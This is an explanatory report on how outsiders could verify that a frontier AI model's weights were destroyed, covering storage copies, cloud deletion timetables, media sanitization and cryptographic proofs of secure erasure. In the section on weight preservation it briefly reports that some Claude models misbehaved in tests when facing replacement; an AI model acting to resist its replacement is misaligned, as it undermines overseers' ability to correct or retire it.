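# Verifying the Deletion of Frontier AI Model Weights

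## What would have to be destroyed when a frontier model is deleted?

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a set of computer files. Nearly all of the data in them is the model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. The rest is a comparatively small amount of code needed to run the model. Deleting the model means destroying the weights. The developer may keep the code and training data and could use them to train a similar model, but would have to pay for another training run. Anyone who keeps the weights can run the model again without that expense, as soon as suitable hardware is available.

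Unlike a missile or a centrifuge, a model can be duplicated by copying a file, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. An order to delete a model therefore has to reach every copy, and outsiders can rely on it only if someone other than the owner checks that the owner obeyed. Researchers who study such checks call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that tests it the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing limits on large training runs, the prover is whoever operates the AI chips. In a deletion, the prover is the developer or the government responsible for it, and the verifier may be a regulator, a court's expert or an international inspectorate.

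### The size of a copy

The size of a weights file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number, so the example here uses one trillion. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes (TB). Engineers often round the weights more coarsely to make a model cheaper to run, which is called quantisation. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up 0.5 TB but loses some accuracy.

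A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, is usually larger than the weights alone because it also holds what the training software needs to resume. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, that typically means a four-byte version of each weight and two four-byte running averages used to calculate its next adjustment, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter.

| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
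|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full training checkpoint (typical) | about 12 | about 12 TB |

Shops sell 20 TB hard drives, each large enough for ten copies of the model at 16 bits, and 2 TB solid-state drives that fit in a pocket. Running the model requires holding its 2 TB of weights in fast memory, which takes 25 data-centre chips with 80 GB each, or seven with 288 GB each. Storing a copy requires none of these chips, and the copy can sit on an unplugged drive for years.

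### Telling one file from another

Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a verifier will often have to reason about a file without seeing its contents. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute and that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whether the file is a photograph or a trillion-parameter model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses a hash of private weights to let a customer check that the model answering queries is the one that earned an advertised test score.

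Hashes are of limited use in verifying deletion because they identify exact files, and a model can survive in an altered file. If an engineer rounds the weights to four bits, or changes one of them imperceptibly, the hash no longer matches, although the model behaves much as before. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests a partial remedy, a cryptographic proof that two hashes belong to sets of weights a given distance apart. Such a proof would expose near-duplicates without disclosing either set. But the holder of both files has to help produce it, and a developer hiding a copy will not.

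The other weakness is that a hash binds the prover to a file without showing that it is the right file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which a prover commits to secret weights, much as with a hash, and then answers spot checks on individual artificial neurons. Its security argument assumes that this commitment is correct, which someone has to establish by other means.

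### From the training cluster to the serving fleet

Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model over ninety days. The weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a crash wipes out hours of work rather than weeks. One 12 TB checkpoint a day adds up to more than 1,000 TB by the end, though the developer may keep only some of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a scheme for verifying limits on training that relies on developers saving periodic snapshots of the weights for later checking. A developer that complied with such a limit would have more to destroy under a deletion order.

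When the training run ends, engineers extract the final weights and begin post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. This produces more checkpoints and several candidate versions. Research and testing teams take copies to work on. Another team quantises the chosen version, perhaps in several formats for different chips. The deployment system then sends the results to data centres in several regions, where servers may keep the file on a local disk as well as in chip memory. Other companies may own some of these data centres. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, addressed models running in a partner's environment separately in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Storage systems also make backups and snapshots automatically, customers may order fine-tuned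 versions (the same weights after some extra training), and developers train smaller models on the large one's outputs, a process called distillation.

Product names are a poor guide to which weights must be destroyed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released the same model as two products in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 had filters that diverted sensitive requests to a weaker system, while Mythos 5 ran with some safeguards lifted. An order to delete "Fable 5" would not have eliminated the model if it left the Mythos 5 weights in place.

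### Who might order a deletion, and who has promised the opposite

Several parties could want a model destroyed. States might agree to cap training compute and apply the cap to existing models, as some draft treaties envisage. A regulator or court might order a company to destroy a model built on data it had no right to use, a remedy that US lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement. A developer might also decide that it cannot protect a dangerous model from theft. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we will delete model weights" if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide and no interim measure, such as an isolated network, would suffice. It expected this to be necessary rarely, if ever. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole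 industry, so the 2025 sentence is weak evidence of what it would do today.

Taking a model out of service is a much smaller step than deleting it, and doesn't show a verifier whether the model's files still exist. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July with a new filter. A retired model may even remain available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept offering it to paying subscribers.

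There is also pressure to preserve weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: in tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse; some users value particular models; researchers can still learn from old ones; and, most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

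The November announcement mentions no exceptions, although the May policy, with its deletion clause, was still in force. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have, partly reconciles the two. In it, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and adds that it will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. A deletion order would therefore override the pledge. But a developer that takes preservation seriously will probably store extra copies of its archive, which inspectors would also have to account for if deletion were ordered.

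### Why preservation is easier to prove

A promise to keep weights is also hard for outsiders to check, since a developer could quietly delete an old model. A proposal called "proof of retention" would make the promise checkable with an existing cryptographic method, the proof of retrievability. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file on the day it archives the model, then periodically posts a short mathematical proof that it still holds a matching file. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the file stays with the developer. The proposal estimates that storage would cost a few hundred dollars a year.

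In such methods, the verifier commonly picks random blocks of the file, and the prover must return a result that it can compute only if it has those blocks. If the prover has lost a fraction *f* of the file, it passes a test of *k* random blocks with probability roughly (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 1% of the file missing and 460 blocks sampled, this probability is about 1%. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to the file beforehand, let the prover repair losses too small for the sampling to catch. These tests cannot show that the file was ever the model. A developer could register a file of zeros and keep it for decades, so the proposal relies on an outside auditor to certify the original.

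The same challenge cannot verify that a developer has deleted the model. A developer without the file cannot answer, but a developer with the file can decline to, and the verifier cannot tell the two apart. Also, one intact copy is enough to prove preservation, whereas proving deletion requires showing that no copy remains anywhere.

### Three claims of rising difficulty

"The model has been deleted" can mean any of three things:

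1. This device no longer holds the weights.
2. Every declared copy is gone.
3. No copy exists anywhere.

A device has a fixed amount of memory, so a verifier with physical access can at least hope to account for all of it. To show that every declared copy is gone, the prover first provides a baseline declaration, an initial list of everything that exists and must be destroyed, and the verifier checks each device it covers in the same way. But a government worried about a dangerous model wants to know that no copy exists anywhere. There is no fixed set of devices to check for that claim, because a copy could be on a former employee's drive, on a thief's server or in an undeclared data centre.

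For some models that claim is already false, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues describe these open-weight frontier models as increasingly powerful and widely adopted. Hugging Face, the main public host for such files, took down one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that many others remained. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Even if Hugging Face deleted them all, the copies people had already downloaded would remain. Verified deletion is therefore realistic only for closed models, whose developers have not released the weights.

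With a closed model, much depends on the developer's declaration of where the copies are, which can be incomplete or incorrect. Suppose a developer has five copies of a model: one in the training cluster's storage, one in a backup, two at serving sites and one on a researcher's drive. It declares the first four, and the verifier confirms that their hashes match and watches the developer wipe them. Every entry in the declaration was correct, but the researcher's drive still holds a working model. If the developer had instead listed all five locations but moved the real backup elsewhere and left a dummy file in its place, the list would have looked complete but contained a false entry. Hashing can expose the dummy if the verifier has a trustworthy fingerprint of the real weights to compare it with, but it can't find copies the developer didn't declare.

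A company may keep dummy files in good faith. The web page for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026, last updated in May) includes security plans from October 2024 to plant "fake model weights" as bait for intruders. If an inspector finds an undeclared two-terabyte file, it may be such a decoy, or it may be a real copy that a dishonest company claims is a decoy. To find out, someone would have to load the file and see whether it works.

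Completeness is hard to verify in other parts of AI governance too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, covers rules about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily rules about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter kind with only a little computing. A deletion order always applies to every copy of the weights, and a developer can break it without any computing by keeping one drive that holds a copy.

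## Which copies survive inside the company and its cloud providers?

An honest declaration can be wrong because a researcher forgot about a drive on their desk, or because storage systems made copies that nobody asked for. Storage systems are set up this way because most companies worry far more about losing data by accident than about keeping it too long. A developer that wants to destroy a model therefore has to get past safeguards against deletion that its own engineers and suppliers built.

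### What a delete command does

Deleting a file on a laptop usually removes only the record of where its data sits on the disk. The data stays there until the computer needs the space. Large storage systems work on the same principle, with more steps. The system removes the pointer that programs use to find the file by name and marks the stored object for deletion. It passes the deletion on to all replicas, the extra copies kept on other machines or in other cities in case a disk fails or a data centre floods. Later, a background process called garbage collection reclaims the space, and new data gradually overwrites the old. Backups are deleted last, on their own schedule, because they are meant to preserve data through changes to the live system.

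Google Cloud, which rents out storage and computing, publishes a timetable for these steps, last updated in May 2024. It commits to deleting customers' data within about 180 days of a request. Suppose a developer keeps a 2 TB weights file there on the default settings, and an engineer issues the delete command on 1 January.

| Day | Date | State of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1–2 January | Marked for deletion and gone from ordinary listings |
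| 7 | 8 January | The developer can no longer restore it with a simple command |
| about 60 | early March | Normally gone from active systems, including replicas |
| 180 at most | 30 June | Gone from Google's backups |

The first week after deletion is a grace period that Google calls soft delete. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, users can restore the file during this time but cannot permanently delete it. Customers can extend the period to 90 days or switch it off. Switching it off affects only later deletions, Google Cloud notes, because files already soft-deleted are kept for the original term. Soft delete also keeps overwritten files, so an engineer who replaces the weights with a file of zeros leaves the weights restorable for another week. Google introduced the feature in March 2024 and turned it on for both new and existing storage. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing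 Cloud Storage soft delete*, customers had ranked accidental and malicious deletion among their main worries about data protection.

Google generally takes about two months to clear data from its active systems, long enough for two major rounds of garbage collection. In Cloud Storage, which would hold a file like this one, Google also destroys the encryption key, which can make the data unreadable well before it is overwritten. Backups take longer because Google makes them daily, weekly and monthly as large snapshots that combine many customers' data, and it reuses the space only after a whole snapshot expires. If a regulator gave a developer thirty days to delete a model, Google's standard process would not guarantee deletion in time.

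The 180-day limit applies to the copies Google makes in running its service, not to copies the developer made deliberately. Google Cloud advises customers to back up critical data in a different project, meaning a separately administered set of resources. Deleting the original project does not delete that backup.

### Copies the command does not reach

Many storage services offer versioning, which keeps earlier versions of a file when someone changes or deletes it. An ordinary delete command then hides the current version but leaves the data in place. To erase the data, an engineer has to delete each old version separately or set a rule that does so after a fixed time.

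Snapshots are harder to see. A disk snapshot usually copies nothing at first. It records which blocks made up the disk at that moment, and the system then does not reuse those blocks. Thirty nightly snapshots of a disk holding a 2 TB weights file may therefore take up little more than 2 TB in total. If an engineer deletes the live file, its blocks remain as long as any snapshot refers to them. This gives a verifier a simple warning sign. If a developer deletes 2 TB and free space hardly changes, something in the system probably still refers to the data.

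Some companies also protect backups from deletion because ransomware attackers often try to destroy them first. They keep tapes in a vault or use write-once storage, which blocks all deletions until a set date. In the strictest configurations, even the company's administrators cannot shorten the term. A developer that had locked its weights in such a system for seven years might be unable to obey a deletion order without destroying the drives or the encryption keys.

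The law can block deletion too. A company that faces a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant evidence, and its lawyers will tell staff to suspend routine deletion, an instruction known as a legal hold. If an author sues over a model that the developer allegedly trained on pirated books, the model itself is evidence. The developer might then face both an order to destroy the weights and a duty to keep them, and would need a court to decide which takes priority.

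Serving machines keep local copies of the weights to make restarts faster, since sending 2 TB over a 10-gigabit network link takes about 27 minutes. Cutting the power erases the AI chips' memory but not the local drive. A server that was away for repair when the deletion instruction went out will come back with its copy intact. If a cloud partner owns the server, the developer can send the instruction but can't inspect the hardware. Each partner also has its own backups and timetable, so a developer that serves its model through three clouds has to wait for the slowest.

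### Old blocks on a solid-state drive

Data may remain on the physical drive even after every command has gone through. Magnetic hard drives normally write new data over old data in the same place, but solid-state drives write it elsewhere. Their flash memory wears out with repeated writing, so a controller inside the drive spreads the writes around. When an engineer overwrites a file, the controller puts the new data into fresh cells and marks the old cells as stale, to be erased when convenient. On a half-empty drive, the entire old file could survive for some time. Ordinary software can't read the stale cells, but a laboratory with direct access to the memory chips may be able to.

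Overwriting the entire drive removes most of the remaining data, but it may miss data in the spare capacity that manufacturers build in and users cannot address. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical memory, of which the user can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB may also contain user data, but that is too little for a frontier model. A 2 TB weights file would need the hidden space of at least 17 such drives, and a version compressed to 0.5 TB would need five. Someone might piece together a model from fragments on many drives, but an intact file on a forgotten drive is a much more likely source.

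The *Guidelines*, also known as SP 800-88, are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) guidance on wiping storage media. The current second revision dates from September 2025. In the public draft of that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and distinguish three methods by the effort they would defeat:

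- **Clear** replaces the data in every location that a user can address. It protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially usable. It typically relies on special commands that reach the areas ordinary writing misses.
- **Destroy** also defeats a laboratory, and leaves the drive unable to store anything again. Incineration and melting are examples.

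Overwriting a solid-state drive through its normal interface may achieve no more than a clear. A purge is more thorough, but the commands for it usually apply to a whole device, so an operator can't use them to erase only one customer's file. The owner also has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. For cloud storage, where the customer never touches the drives, the draft suggests that destroying the encryption key may be the only practical way to purge.

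Physical destruction can also fail. The draft warns that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave parts readable. It also advises against shredding or pulverising, except for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely. Google's 2024 document, which follows the guideline's first revision, still lists crushing and shredding for drives that Google cannot erase. A deletion agreement would have to name the method and the standard. For the technical details, NIST's notice of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) refers readers to IEEE 2883, a separate engineering standard, or equivalent specifications.

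In this draft guidance, verification means checking whether the technique worked, which is narrower than its meaning in arms control. After destruction, someone inspects the remains. After a clear or a purge by command, someone checks that the tool reported success, looks for errors and examines the health of the drive. These checks are sensible for a company disposing of its own equipment, since it has no reason to fool itself, but a foreign inspector would be relying on a report from a drive and a tool that the other side controls.

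### How often engineers get deletion wrong

The timetables and methods so far assume that someone has told the system to delete the right things. Facebook, now Meta, has measured how often its engineers fail to do that. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos et al., 2020) describes a framework the company built to manage deletion in its social networks. The company's products used tens of thousands of interlinked types of data. When a user deletes a photo, for example, the system should also delete the record of who appears in it. DELF requires engineers to specify, for each type of link, what should happen when the item at one end is deleted.

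Between April and July 2019, when the system did not yet require developers to plan for deletion, 40 Instagram developers created 70 new types of link and handled deletion for 14 of them (20%). Requiring developers to specify how deletion would work helped a great deal. A privacy expert reviewed 334 specifications written over four days in June 2019 and found 326 (97.6%) correct. The errors still amounted to about two new mistakes a day at Facebook.

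Older code was a larger problem. In roughly the year to April 2019, DELF found 3,266 cases in which developers had failed to handle the deletion of a link. Most arose because developers had written deletion code by hand and had not updated it when the product changed. In one case, engineers building Facebook's dating service reused a mailbox component from 2015. The deletion code recognised ordinary Facebook accounts but not the new dating accounts, so closing a dating account would have left all the user's private messages undeleted. DELF detected the error while the company was still testing the service internally.

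AI developers face a similar risk whenever they move a model to new infrastructure or start serving it through a new product. A script that deletes the weights from every location in use last year will miss one that another team added in March. The numbers don't carry over directly, because specifying links between data types is a different task from finding copies of a large file, but they do suggest how demanding a standard of zero surviving copies is. If a company had 100 places to clear and an independent 97.6% chance of handling each correctly, it would clear all of them only about 9% of the time. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also assume that developers are honest, so these are error rates for people who were trying to comply.

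Deletion can itself create a copy. Whenever Facebook's DELF deletes something, it writes an encrypted restoration log from which engineers can rebuild the deleted items, and keeps each entry for 90 days. In July 2018, before DELF had these logs, Facebook engineers discovered that a bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten engineering teams spent 70 days restoring videos from backups, and lost some for good because the bug had gone unnoticed for longer than the backups were kept. After the logs were introduced, two engineers took 12 hours to restore about 100 million device records that had been deleted by accident. A verifier should therefore ask whether the developer's deletion tools can restore deleted data, and for how long.

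### The Beijing case

A criminal case in Beijing concerned an engineer surnamed Wang, who worked on AI-generated short dramas and deliberately deleted AI models. His company had moved his department's data from an old computing cluster to a new one and told staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. Wang's old login still worked, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). On the afternoon of 3 September 2024, he looked on the old cluster for his department's folder and couldn't find it. He then opened the AI games department's folder, entered a command to force-delete everything inside and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

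The folder contained several of the company's models for generating and rendering 3D objects, along with their training data. Wang maintained that he had deleted it by mistake. Prosecutors used his chat messages to show that he had been doing private jobs on the company's computers and had deleted the folder on purpose. He received a sentence of five years and ten months, and an appeal court upheld it in June 2026.

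It remains unclear how much of the data was lost. IT之家 reported that the deletion "affected" about 89 TB, which could mean anything from a temporary outage to a total loss. 北京新闻 reported in *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) that the court-ordered compensation of about 204,000 yuan, less than $30,000, covered the labour and computing needed to repair the data. Such a small sum is consistent with the company restoring most of its files from other copies or retraining some inexpensive models, but neither outlet reported what it recovered. Although the deliberate deletion ran for most of a day and was examined by prosecutors and two courts, there is still no public answer to whether copies of the deleted data survived, which a verifier would need to know.

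The old login is the more useful detail for an inspector. The company had announced that access to the old cluster was over, and its staff had acknowledged the message, but nobody had disabled Wang's account. Policy records are weak evidence of who could read or copy a file, so an inspector would want the system's list of working accounts.

### What an honest company could account for

In NIST's draft guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is. They call locating it a critical first step but place that step outside the document's scope, and they warn that an organisation that skips it will probably lose control of some media. A deletion agreement would depend on this step, and an outsider would have to work out where the copies of the weights are from several kinds of record.

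| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Which servers and drives the company owns, where they are and which it has scrapped | Drives that staff bought privately |
| Access and transfer logs | Which accounts and machines read the weights, and when | What happened to the data afterwards |
| Backup and snapshot catalogues | Which backups include the weights, and when they expire | Copies that staff made by hand |
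| Cloud providers' deletion records | When each service confirmed a deletion | Copies in other accounts or with other providers |

Google tracks every storage device in its data centres with barcodes and asset tags from purchase to destruction. When a customer deletes a whole project, Google's systems send a deletion signal to each affected service and repeat it until the service acknowledges it. An inspector could ask for those acknowledgements and compare the developer's inventory with other companies' records, such as drive manufacturers' invoices and monthly cloud bills. An inspector reading the storage bill would probably notice a thousand terabytes of old checkpoints but could easily miss a single 2 TB file.

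Access logs matter most for copies that people made by hand, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Serving machines may read the weights every time they restart, and research jobs read them too, so the log of a widely used model could contain many thousands of legitimate reads, any of which could have produced a copy. Companies also delete logs to save space. If a developer keeps access logs for one year and trained the model three years ago, nobody can reconstruct who copied the early checkpoints.

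An honest developer with good records could probably account for nearly all the copies in its managed storage and, after about six months, show that the backups had expired. For researchers' machines and portable drives, it would have to rely on old logs and staff memory. It would do much better if it had restricted and recorded every copy since the start of training, so an agreement that may one day require deletion should require that record-keeping long before any deletion order. A dishonest developer could edit most of the same records, so an inspector would want evidence from the storage hardware itself.

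## Can a computer prove that its memory has been erased?

A drive may falsely report that it has wiped itself if the prover has altered its hardware or software. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier instead makes the device fill its whole memory with data the verifier chooses, then checks that the device holds that data. If the memory has a fixed size and the new data takes up all of it, there is no room for anything else.

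The verifier doesn't need to recognise the weights, or even see them. A developer can evade a search by hash by rounding the weights to four bits, but a full memory has no room for the rounded version either. But the procedure also destroys everything else on the device, so the operator will want to copy its other software and data elsewhere first, and an inspector would have to watch those copies.

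Cryptographers developed these proofs to clear malware from cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, before installing new software. The owner of an infected sensor wants the wipe to work, but with frontier weights the owner is the one suspected of cheating, and may have the money and engineers to rebuild the hardware.

### Sending the device random data

The name and the basic method come from Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). Their main protocol has four steps:

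1. The verifier generates random data as large as the device's writable memory and sends it.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The device takes the last part of the data, at least 128 bits, as a key, and uses it to compute a keyed hash of all the rest. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
4. The verifier computes the same keyed hash from its own copy and compares the two.

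Random data cannot be compressed, so the device cannot store it in less space. The key comes last, so the device cannot start hashing until it has received all the data, and it has to keep all of it until then. With an ordinary hash, a cheating device could update the fingerprint as each piece of data arrived and then discard the piece, finishing with the correct fingerprint and its old contents intact.

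On a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took 59 seconds, and the fastest of three keyed hashes took another 28. The program needed a few hundred bytes of working memory, which it could not fill with random data while running. Perito and Tsudik suggest including that space in the keyed hash, since its contents are predictable on an honest device.

Wiping several devices together creates another way to cheat. If they all receive the same data and key, a compromised device can ignore the data, intercept a correct answer from another device and repeat it. Perito and Tsudik therefore give each device its own key. A data centre full of identical servers would need the same precaution.

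The protocol assumes that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. Both assumptions are harder to meet when the owner is determined to keep the weights. A device with a hidden extra memory chip could fill the memory the verifier knows about and keep the weights on that chip. Perito and Tsudik note that no software check can work in general against modified hardware.

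### How many challenges are enough

The verifier can save time by checking a random sample of the memory, as in the tests that a developer has kept a file. If a cheating device has failed to store a fraction *f* of the prescribed data, *k* random challenges catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 1% of the data missing and 500 challenges, the detection rate is about 99.3%. Perito and Tsudik report a rate of 99.94% for a similar example with 512 challenges, but their formula gives about 99.4%.

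A smaller hidden share takes more challenges to find. A 2 TB model would occupy 13% of a server with 15 TB of storage, and 36 challenges would expose it with the same 99.3% probability. If the developer spread the model evenly over 10,000 such servers, it would occupy 0.0013% of the total, and the verifier would need about 377,000 challenges, or 38 per server. Sampling therefore takes little effort even across a large data centre, provided the prover cannot predict the challenges and the verifier includes every machine.

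### Computing the data from a short seed

Sending a device enough data to fill its memory is slow when the memory is large or the connection is poor. In later schemes, the verifier sends only a short random seed, and the device computes the rest of the data from it. But a device that can compute the data once may be able to cheat by computing it again when asked, instead of storing it. The schemes therefore have to make recomputing slow or impossible for a device that is using part of its memory to keep what it should have erased.

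They do this by arranging the computation as a graph, a set of points with one-way arrows between them and no loops. Each point *v* gets a label, a short string that the device computes as

*l*(*v*) = *h*(*v* ‖ *l*(*v*₁) ‖ … ‖ *l*(*v*ₙ))

Here *h* is a hash function that depends on the seed, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the points with arrows leading into *v*, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. The device cannot compute a point's label until it has the labels of all the points leading into that point. After working through the graph, it stores a prescribed set of labels, which fill its memory.

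The shape of the graph determines whether a cheat can save memory with little extra computation. In a simple chain of 1,000 points, each leading to the next, a cheat could keep every tenth label and recompute any of the others with at most nine hashes, which frees 90% of the memory. Designers study such shortcuts with a pebble game, in which each pebble stands for a label in memory and each placement stands for one hash. A player may put a pebble on a point only when every point leading into it already has one, and may remove pebbles at any time. In a good graph, a player with too few pebbles either can't finish or needs a great many moves.

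Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, used this approach to build hash functions that a device cannot compute with a given amount of storage but can compute with slightly more. A correct answer shows that the device used practically all of its memory. The messages are short, but the computing time grows with the square of the memory, which is tolerable for a sensor. A server with 130 GiB of memory (about 140 GB), divided into 32-byte labels, would need to compute about 2 × 10¹⁹ hashes, which would take more than 10,000 years at 40 million hashes a second.

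Karvelas and Kiayias (2014), in *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, reduced the computing time to little more than proportional to the memory, also with short messages, but their guarantee is weaker and covers only 1/32 of the memory. There may be no known way to cheat by keeping data in the other 31/32, but the proof doesn't rule it out. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* calls this kind of shortfall an unproven gap. On a 20 TB drive, the guarantee would cover 625 GB, leaving enough space for nine copies of a 2 TB model.

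### Keeping out an outside helper

All of these schemes fail if the device can use another machine during the test. A server could forward each challenge to a second machine, which would hold the prescribed data and return the right answer, and the server would pass without erasing its own memory. Designers therefore assumed that the device was isolated, able to communicate only with the verifier while the test ran.

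Perito and Tsudik proposed enforcing this by jamming other radio signals. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objected that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. He proposed using distance instead. The verifier measures how long an answer takes, and the helper can be no further away than half that time multiplied by the speed of the signal. He proved, within a standard model of protocol security, that no erasure protocol is secure when the helper's distance is unrestricted, so some limit of this kind is unavoidable. He also gave a protocol that is secure in that model if the helper is kept beyond a minimum distance, however small.

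But that model treats messages as abstract symbols and cannot measure how much memory a cheating device has kept. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device could discard parts of the prescribed data once earlier challenges had made them irrelevant. They developed three protocols with a time limit on every answer and a proven bound on the chance of successful cheating. In one, the verifier sends random data as large as the memory. In the other two, the device computes the data from a seed. One of these uses a single large graph, and the other uses many small ones for speed.

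The device in these protocols first fills its memory, with or without outside help, and then answers a series of challenges, each requesting one random block. Looking up a stored block is almost instant, so the verifier can set a time limit too short for the device to consult a distant helper. The limit must also be too short for the device to recompute a missing label, and Bursuc and colleagues designed their graphs with this in mind. Whichever labels a cheating device keeps, at least as many labels as it left out will each take a long chain of hashes to compute, with each hash depending on the one before. The verifier picks a graph in which this chain is too long for the device to compute within the limit.

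If the device should hold *m* labels but has kept the equivalent of only *M′*, its chance of passing *r* rounds is at most (*M′*/*m*)ʳ, plus a negligible term. This is the sampling formula again, with *f* as the missing share. In the paper's example, a device with 100 KB of memory keeps 6 KB of malware, and 112 rounds reduce its chance of passing to below one in a thousand.

The graphs also let the device compute the labels in almost exactly the space they will finally occupy, by writing new labels over old ones. This matters for a full wipe because a scheme that needed a large working area would leave the erasure of that area unproven.

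### Seven protocols on real devices

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of these protocols on three small Texas Instruments microcontrollers. One was Karame and Li's 2015 refinement of Perito and Tsudik's protocol. A laptop about a metre away acted as verifier over Bluetooth. The researchers erased 2 KB on two of the chips and up to 8 KB on the third, because erasing more risked overwriting the running program. The table gives the total time with the fastest hash function for each chip.

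| Protocol | Allows for a distant helper | Share of memory erased | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data with keyed hash (Perito–Tsudik) | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Karame–Li refinement | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Graph with quadratic time (Dziembowski) | No | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Graph with near-linear time (Karvelas–Kiayias) | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
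| Timed answers, random data (Bursuc) | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Timed answers, one large graph (Bursuc) | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Timed answers, many small graphs (Bursuc) | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol performed best in every case. Sending random data worked well on the slower chips but badly on the CC2652, where each message had to pass through a more complex version of Bluetooth. The choice of hash function mattered even more. With the slowest hash function, the large-graph protocol took nearly four minutes to erase 2 KB on the FR5994. Every protocol except the many-small-graphs one scored poorly on at least one of the features compared.

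The 90% figure comes from using 71 timed rounds, enough to limit a cheat's chance of success to one in a thousand. Proving 99% erasure to the same standard would take nearly 700 rounds, which Gil-Pons and colleagues consider inefficient over Bluetooth. A data-centre network is fast enough to run hundreds of rounds easily. But the quadratic scheme would not perform as well on servers. It did well because 8 KB is tiny, and 15 TB of storage is nearly two billion times as much.

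### From sensors to AI servers

In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design tried the method on the kind of hardware that runs frontier models. Amodo wanted to check what AI clusters are being used for, and to wipe their memory often so that an operator couldn't carry hidden data from one job to the next. It therefore wanted each wipe to take only minutes. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the experiments, which use the large-graph construction of Bursuc and colleagues.

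Much of the difficulty came from the operating system. Ordinary programs don't write to physical memory directly. The system gives each one virtual addresses and decides where to store the data, which may be on a disk. If a program tries to fill all the memory, Linux may move some of its data to disk or shut the program down to free memory. Amodo's engineers therefore built a stripped-down version of Linux with the wiping program inside its core. They tested it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The program wiped all of an attached solid-state drive and all but roughly 100 MB of the 2 GB of main memory.

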